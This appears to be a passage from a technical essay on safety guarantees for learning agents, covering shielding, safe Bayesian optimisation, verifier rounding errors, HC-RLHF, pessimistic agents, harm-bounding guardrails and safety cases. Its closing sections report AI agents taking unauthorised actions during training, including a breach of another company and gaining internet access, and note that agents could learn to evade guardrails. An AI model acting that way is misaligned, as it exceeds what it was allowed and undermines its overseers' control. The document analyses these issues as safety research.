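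If the noise is Gaussian, it is unbounded, so no bounded set contains every possible next state. The shield's guarantee must then allow for a small risk ε from the noise in addition to the risk δ that the model is wrong.

### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses both risks in a less restrictive test. REVEL never lets the agent leave the invariant, but this shield does if the fallback policy could bring the agent back within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. If we again assume the true dynamics are known and the invariant is [−1, 1], the shield would let the helicopter move from 0.6 to between 1.0 and 1.2, because the fallback would return it to between 0.4 and 0.7 at the next step.

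For each proposed action, the shield uses Gaussian processes to predict the N steps that would follow under the fallback. It approximates each prediction by a normal distribution and computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 1 − ε_t. The agent takes the action only if all the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the last lies within the invariant. By the union bound, the violation probability of a run is at most the sum of the ε_t. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the model's error margins are correct and the true distributions are close enough to normal.

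In the experiments, most episodes had a theoretical safety probability of at least 0.98. The published table gives ε_t = 10⁻⁵, but its bounds match ε_t = 10⁻⁴, since a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step adds up to 2% over 200 steps.

These bounds also seem too optimistic. Goodall and Belardinelli extend each ellipsoid 3.72 standard deviations from its center in every direction, which is correct for ε_t = 10⁻⁴ with one state variable. With the four variables of the cart-pole task, such an ellipsoid contains only about 99.2% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%, and the proof requires about 4.85 standard deviations. The true risk is probably much lower than 0.8% per step, because many states outside the ellipsoid are still safe.

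The method is faster than checking simulated runs, which would require about 46,000 runs for every action to establish a risk of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli timed both approaches on the cart-pole task, looking 100 steps ahead. Their method took 6.5 seconds to choose an action, while 5,000 simulated runs took 116 seconds. With a five-step lookahead, their method still took 0.75 seconds, which would be far too slow for the race car that chose 60 actions per second.

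At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks, while CPO had violations on eight. On one version of the cart-pole task, the shielded agent earned a reward of 31, compared with 152 for CPO, but CPO broke the safety rule in 2% of episodes. The learned policy was still unsafe without its shield.

Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had accurate error margins. These violations don't contradict the theorem, which assumes accurate margins, but they happened when a learning agent most needs protection. Someone must also know enough about the dynamics to construct the fallback policy and its invariant, even though the agent treats the dynamics as unknown.

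The hardest task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned 1,000 points, the full reward for not falling. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the fallback policy and its small invariant, and suggest that robots like this one may need fallback policies that recover from a wider range of states.

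## What each guarantee takes on trust

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions that its proof can't establish. The following example shows what happens to each method when an assumption is false.

A robot starts 4 m from the edge of a platform and makes three moves of 1 m towards it. A verifier uses a model in which each move is wrong by at most 0.2 m. In this model the robot travels at most 3.6 m, so the verifier proves that it never falls. If errors could reach 0.4 m, the robot might travel 4.2 m, and the verifier could not prove that it is safe.

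A learner assumes instead that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. It has to keep the total probability of failure below 5% over 1,000 episodes, or 3,000 moves. Under a union bound, each move can have a failure probability of about 1.7 in 100,000, which requires a margin of 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.215 m. The learner puts the robot's furthest position at about 3.65 m and also concludes that it is safe.

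In reality, a wheel slips once in 10,000 moves and the robot slides 1.5 m too far, which is enough to send it over the edge. The chance of at least one slip in 3,000 moves is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. The verifier's certificate implies a risk of zero, and the learner's implies a risk of at most 5%.

A test of 1,000 episodes would probably not reveal the problem, because the robot has a 74% chance of completing them all without a fall. The resulting certificate would still be correct, since at δ = 5% it bounds the violation probability at 0.3% per episode and the true probability is 0.03%. But a bound of 0.3% allows an average of three falls per 1,000 episodes, and the test itself has a 26% chance of causing at least one fall.

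The mistake was in the model, so more computing time wouldn't have corrected the verifier's result. An engineer who knows about the slips can add them to the model. If the model allows one slip per episode on top of the ordinary errors, the robot can travel up to 5.1 m in three moves and 3.9 m in two, so the verifier approves only two moves. If every move can slip, it approves only one.

The learner's mistake is harder to notice in the data. Most records of 3,000 moves contain no slip, and in the long run slips raise the standard deviation only from 0.05 to 0.052 m. The learner relied on the normal distribution to extrapolate from ordinary errors to events that happen once in 60,000 moves. Conformal prediction avoids this extrapolation, but it needs at least 59,999 recorded moves to set a margin for such rare events. About six of those moves would be slips, so the margin would be at least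 1.5 m.

### Norm bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation

SafeOpt and similar methods, known as safe Bayesian optimisation, need an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown safety function. Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when B is wrong. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function whose norm they knew, and counted the runs with at least one unsafe choice:

| How they set the error margins | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
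|---|---|
| True norm, δ = 1% | 0 |
| A quarter of the true norm, δ = 1% | 1,338 |
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |

With the rule of thumb β = 2, the margins failed somewhere in 27% of data sets on average across 100 random functions. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the margins probably held almost always for some functions and failed almost always for others.

B is hard to set correctly because the norm doesn't correspond to anything an engineer usually knows. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, a bell-shaped hill of height 1 and the same width as the kernel has a norm of 1. Making the hill 30% narrower makes its norm infinite, but its steepest slope only 43% greater. An engineer who knows the slope to within a factor of 1.5 therefore can't tell whether B = 1 is right or no value of B is large enough.

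Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. Formulas based on a finite number of function values generally give only lower bounds, since the function could vary sharply between the measured points. Setting B very high as a precaution can stop exploration, and tuning it by trial and error would require unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on such a bound.

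The kernel's settings, such as its width, cause similar trouble. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions safety violations caused by wrong settings, and notes that it is often unclear how to choose the right ones for an unknown function.

Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that implementations with a rule-of-thumb β have still worked well on real robots. Where a crash would only spoil an experiment, they recommend methods that accept a few crashes and explore faster.

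### Replacing the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which doesn't use the norm for safety. It needs the limit L on how quickly the function can change, and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. If a measurement at s′ gives y, the algorithm certifies s when

y − E − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, with y = 2.5, E = 0.3, L = 1 and h = 0, LoSBO certifies every point within 2.2 of s′ as safe, because the true value at s′ is at least 2.2 and can't fall below zero within that distance. This argument doesn't involve probability, so LoSBO has a worst-case guarantee during training. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide where to explore, but a bad choice of β can no longer make it unsafe.

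In tests on several classes of artificial functions, LoSBO stayed safe and performed better than SafeOpt given a valid norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores well, and suspect that it sometimes doesn't.

L and E are easier to interpret than a norm, but someone still has to know them. Estimating L from data would require measurements, which would themselves have to be safe. A single measurement error above E could also lead LoSBO to certify an unsafe choice, much as a single slip invalidates the verifier's model of the robot.

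*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. At each step, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates their norms and discards about the top 8%. It then sets B to the largest remaining norm or the value predicted by a neural network trained to estimate the norm, whichever is higher. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more like the true one and the estimate gets tighter.

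In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available time with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum safely, and it also improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

The settings in these experiments allow a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low and a 1% chance that noise causes the algorithm to err. The proven probability of safety is therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure holds only with 99% confidence.

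The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution, so their method amounts to assuming a prior. Instead of guessing B, an engineer has to trust that the random functions resemble the true function.

Other papers address different assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows any noise that the designer can sample, which could include rare slips, but still assumes a known norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much larger than the risk in a single iteration.

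### Independent noise and a fixed environment

Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both assume independent, normal noise, which rules out rare slips. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem for Gaussian processes allows other kinds of noise if R is large enough, but the robot's slips raise the required R from 0.05 to about 0.35 m. This makes the noise part of every margin seven times as wide.

The robot's bound of 3.65 m adds up three separate margins, so it doesn't require the three errors to be independent. Assuming independence would give a tighter bound of 3.35 m, because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, the robot would pass 3.35 m in only one episode in 40,000. But if a worn wheel makes all three errors the same in each episode, the robot passes 3.35 m in about 1% of episodes.

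Averaging also reduces error less when the errors are dependent. If a damaged sensor always reads 2° too low, the average of a hundred readings is still 2° too low, but the calculated margin of error shrinks as if the errors were independent.

Most of the proofs also assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose the robot's moves gradually lengthen from 1.0 to 1.2 m over 1,000 episodes. A learner that averages all its data then estimates a length of 1.1 m with a standard error of less than 2 mm, even though the estimate is 10 cm too short. The exploring rover has a similar weakness, because it keeps the highest lower bound it has ever calculated for each cell. If the ground later subsides, the rover still relies on the old bound to certify the cell.

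Discarding old data would help, but the margins could then never become very small. The designer would also have to know how quickly the environment can change.

### Calibrated neural networks

Methods that learn the dynamics need calibrated error margins, meaning margins that hold for all states and actions at all times. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption very common, but ensembles of neural networks are not guaranteed to satisfy it. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) described calibration as an open question, especially for data unlike the model's training data.

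The usual fix is to rescale the uncertainty using data the networks haven't seen. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a general technique for this, which improved learning agents' performance. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an ensemble of five networks and sets aside a tenth of the data after each episode. It then searches between 0.01 and 100 for the scaling factor that gives the smallest calibration error on that tenth.

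This can correct uncertainty that is generally too small, but it does little about rare events. A tenth of the robot's 3,000 moves is 300, and 300 moves have only a 3% chance of including a slip. Even with unlimited data, a model that is perfect except for the slips would look almost perfectly calibrated, because its 95% intervals would contain 94.99% of the outcomes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases. It recommends checking the uncertainty just before violations separately from the uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states.

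Optimisation makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, points out that an agent searching for the highest predicted return can find and exploit the places where its model is wrong. Suppose 100 policies all have a true cost of 1, and the predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.5 on average. An agent minimising predicted cost chooses that policy, whose 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't contain the true cost. Each interval was correctly calibrated by itself, but the agent chose this policy because its prediction was the lowest. This is why the assumption requires the margins to hold for all states and actions jointly.

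*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that its fast substitute for a Gaussian process usually underestimates uncertainty. The paper corrects for this with conformal prediction, which needs a lot of data when the failure probability has to be very small.

### The wrong unsafe set

A verifier also needs a correct description of what is unsafe. The proof that the robot travels at most 3.6 m might refer to its centre. If the front wheels are half a metre ahead of the centre, they can reach 4.1 m and go over the edge. The proof is valid and the movement model is accurate, but the unsafe set should have started at 3.5 m.

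Statistical methods share this weakness, since a learner avoids only the events that its cost function counts. One advantage of testing on the real robot is that someone watching may notice a wheel hanging over the edge even if the software records a safe position.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it first gives 1. The order of operations can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

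Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a proof. The verifier they used checks whether a network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. They adjusted the brightness of real images until the verifier could only just certify them, then searched nearby for images that the running network labelled differently. They tested 64 images with five implementations of the network's calculations and found such mislabelled images in 82 of the 320 cases.

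A second verifier, CROWN, certified none of these borderline images, because its looser bounds left some room for error. Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue false certificates too, but only by designing the network themselves.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately tampered with networks to make them behave normally on some computers and misclassify almost everything on others, depending on the precision or order of the calculations. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of this hidden behaviour. They also proved that a verifier can cover the exact result and still miss results that a real computer might produce.

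A more recent study, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), found little danger from rounding errors in ordinary networks. Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier that calculates exactly. At the usual distances, a search found no counterexample to any certificate for a test image. Counterexamples existed for specially constructed images, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. When Murray altered the networks to amplify rounding errors about a millionfold, the search found counterexamples to between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

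Murray addresses this by calculating how far rounding could move the network's output and requiring that much extra margin before certifying an image. The share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.4% to 95.3% on handwritten digits, but from 36.0% to 27.5% on a harder set of colour photographs. With 64-bit arithmetic, the share did not fall. The method takes a few milliseconds per image, but the current program handles only simple fully connected networks. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program.

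These studies concern image classifiers, but the same problem affects policy verifiers. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, CORA, NeuralSAT and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. For the robot, rounding a position near 3.6 m changes it by about a ten-millionth of a metre, while the proof has a margin of 0.4 m. If the robot's network came from ordinary training, the slips are a much greater danger than rounding. If it came from an untrusted supplier, the engineer should use a verifier that accounts for rounding on the computer that will run the network.

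### How small δ should be

A failure probability δ of 5% may be acceptable if a fall breaks a wheel, but not if it could kill someone. The risk of a violation also grows with the number of robots. If a company trains 1,000 robots separately with δ = 5%, the guarantee allows violations in 50 of the training runs on average. To keep the chance of any violation across the fleet below 1%, each robot needs a δ of one in 100,000.

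Under the learner's assumptions, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million widens the robot's margin only from 0.215 to 0.314 m. Its furthest position becomes 3.94 m, still short of the edge. The certificate now appears 50,000 times as strong, but the true chance of a fall is still 26%.

The chance of failure is at most δ plus the chance that the assumptions are false. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are false, lowering δ from 5% to 1% reduces this bound from 6% to 2%. Lowering δ to one in a million brings the bound to just over 1%, and no smaller δ can bring it below 1%. Further effort is better spent checking the assumptions.

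Direct tests need fewer assumptions, but the number of runs grows with 1/ε and only with ln(1/δ), so it is the low violation probability that makes them expensive. For catastrophic harm, the most relevant risk is that a robot passes its test and then fails in use. If p is its chance of a fall per episode, the probability that it passes n test episodes and then falls within the next N is

(1 − p)^n · (1 − (1 − p)^N).

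If the slipping robot is tested for 1,000 episodes and then used for 1,000, the probability that it passes every test and then falls at least once in use is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 19%. When the number of test episodes n is much larger than the number of episodes of use N, this probability is at most about 0.37·N/n, whatever the chance p of a fall in each episode. To keep it below one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes of use, the robot would need about 3.7 million test episodes without a fall.

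Few projects can run that many tests on real machines. An engineer who can't accept even one fall therefore has to either find out what could cause one, for instance by measuring the floor's grip, or make falling physically impossible with a railing.

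## Language models and general agents

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text it has received, and its action is the response it writes. A model that works as an agent can also run programs, change files and send messages. Nobody can list every possible consequence of these actions, and the safety rule usually requires a judgement, such as whether a response would help someone commit a crime.

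Most of the methods for helicopters and rovers don't carry over to language models. A verifier needs an exact description of the unsafe outputs. Current tools also have trouble with some networks of a few million parameters, and even small language models have over a billion. The rover method relied on a limit on how quickly safety changes between neighbouring cells, but changing one word turns "How do I kill this process?" into "How do I kill this person?" Most budget algorithms keep records for each state, but long conversations almost never repeat exactly.

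A shield still works for exactly defined rules, such as "never change a file outside this folder", but it can't determine whether a program the model writes inside the folder is dangerous. Statistical tests carry over best to language models, because they need only sample runs and a way to score them.

### Testing a model trained on human feedback

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the better response a higher score. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′ is

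1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, a harmful answer can still score well by being very helpful, just as enough reward can offset the penalty for a crash.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. It then trains the language model to maximise reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold τ. Like other Seldonian algorithms, HC-RLHF tests this one candidate on separate data, here held-out prompts, and returns "no solution found" if an upper bound on the average cost exceeds τ.

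This bound holds with probability 1 − δ and equals m + t·s/√n, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n test costs, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large n. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the margin added to the mean is only 0.1. In training, the recommended settings give a margin of about 3.4 with batches of 64 responses, because the method estimates the cost from these small batches and multiplies the uncertainty by a safety factor. A model that meets the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily, although the extra caution may lower its reward.

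Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, on a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average harmfulness score but has no safety test. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the HC-RLHF version less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, a difference that could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

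To check the guarantee, the method was run 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 prompts, δ = 10% and τ = 0. It never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen 4% of the time. But all 30 candidates were safe and passed the safety test, so the method would have done equally well without the test. The experiment doesn't show how reliably the test rejects an unsafe model.

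Llama was also trained with stricter thresholds, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at every threshold down to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial.

### What the bound on harmfulness covers

The theorem applies only to the model that HC-RLHF returns, not to the models that exist during training. It bounds the average cost, as scored by the learned cost model, over prompts like those in the test set. Like any expected-cost budget, this bound can allow rare disasters. If 1% of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49 and the model passes with τ = 0.

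The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from comparisons, so its scores would fit the data equally well if 5 were added to all of them, but that shift could make a safe language model count as unsafe. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps give zero a meaning, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. A bound on the average cost is therefore useful only if someone has checked what a score of zero means in practice.

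The proof assumes that the average test cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. It also assumes that prompts stay the same after release, which is much less realistic. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

### Why training needs its own safeguards

The lack of a guarantee during training matters little if the model only writes answers for a scoring program, but more if it can act on other computers. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed unauthorised actions by its models during training and testing, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to deploy, while the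 largest planned run stayed on hold. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one briefly gained limited internet access. Singh reported for Reuters that training resumed on 1 October without internet access, and that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A safety test of the finished model can't prevent harm before the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company had no plans to release them.

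### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

Two theoretical proposals would cover an agent's whole operation, including while it is still learning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a possibly infinite list of world-models, each predicting what follows any history of actions and observations. Each model has a prior weight, and Bayes' rule raises the weights of those that predict well.

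At every step, the agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a share β, such as 95%, of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward under these models. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can ask a mentor, such as a trusted person, to choose an action. It asks if the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

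Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The main safety theorem states that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a copy of the true model in which all rewards become zero forever once E happens, and c is the copy's weight relative to the original.

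Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so they fit the data equally well. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The guarantee can fail only if misleading data lower the true model's weight far below its prior, which is unlikely by a gambling argument like the one for the rover's margins.

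The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which is a major advantage over a cost function. But the theorem applies to successes as well as disasters, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of disaster would probably also avoid being the first to cure a disease.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. They can't say how long this takes, because in some environments a single mistake has permanent consequences.

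The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The true world-model is on the list, with a weight above zero.
- The agent's models are complex enough to recognise E.
- True rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

The mentor also has to avoid causing E, since the theorem restricts only the agent's own choices.

The required β depends heavily on the true model's weight. With w = 1% and c = 10%, a failure probability of 5% requires β = 0.99995. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, and the true model takes 100 bits, 1 − β has to be about 4 × 10⁻³³, and the agent would have to take almost every conceivable model seriously. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, which would raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

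Computation is the main obstacle. A list of all computable world-models is large enough to make the first assumption plausible, but nobody can calculate the weights for it in practice. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action another system is about to take. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guardrail weights competing theories of the world. Each theory predicts the probability that the action will cause harm. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories and blocks the action if that prediction exceeds a limit.

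Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average prediction is about 3.6%, but if theory C is true, the action is far more dangerous. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, it drops theory C and puts the risk at 2%. With α = 0.03, it keeps all three and puts the risk at 60%.

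By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action at any time, even if the data are not independent. If the three theories started with equal weights and δ is 10%, α must be below 0.033. The guardrail then has to include theory C, and it would probably block the action.

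For independent data from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and pick the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, which is again theory C in the example. After enough observations, this theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. An agent's data are also rarely independent, because its earlier results affect what it does next.

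Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on an artificial task with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In this task, a guarantee at δ = 10% requires α below about 0.0001, which makes the guardrail overcautious. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, but the theorem provides no guarantee for them.

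As with probabilistic shields, small risks add up over an episode. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the risk limit was 10% per action.

The guarantee depends on how each theory defines harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set until the first recording error. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

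As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the true theory must have a prior weight above zero. For a language model with internet access, that theory would have to describe the users, the software and everything else that the model's actions affect. A short list of theories is easy to compute with but almost certainly leaves out the true one. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that require only partial theories, but leave this as an open problem.

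They also lack an efficient way to calculate the weights and find the most pessimistic plausible theory before every action. They suggest training neural networks to estimate both, but the guarantee would then depend on the networks' accuracy. An agent trained against such a guardrail might also learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### Arguing for safety without a bound

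For very rare harms, direct testing can't replace high-probability bounds, because it would take too many runs and the model keeps changing during training.

Aviation and nuclear engineers also have to judge risks they can't measure directly, and often use a safety case to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that reviewers can challenge separately.

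Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, will assess four such claims about OpenAI's models. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could refute any of these claims, even though nobody can give a reliable probability for them. Guessed probabilities could mislead. For example, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures have the same cause.

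In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include tamper-proof records of agents' actions and alerts that can pause a run automatically.

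OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The post's overview of these stages gives no numerical probability of harm. Reviewers judge whether the safeguards together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports from the post that OpenAI can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this measures response speed, not the likelihood of harm.

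Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for advanced AI because most concentrate on the decision to release a model. In established industries, a safety case covers a system from its design until it goes out of service. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions throughout its development, not just because test planes didn't crash. OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism, but cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training stages or later use.

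A model can also pass its tests and still fail in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. A safety case that relied on the old tests would have been wrong, even if it was clearly argued.

Another danger is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues link this to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a good safety case does collect evidence, if work on it starts early enough to change the design. This answer is reasonable, but it requires developers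 to look for evidence against their own claims and to stop a run if they find it.

Outside reviewers can help, because they have less reason to approve a run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, another independent evaluator, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind their conclusions, so the public may not be able to check every claim.
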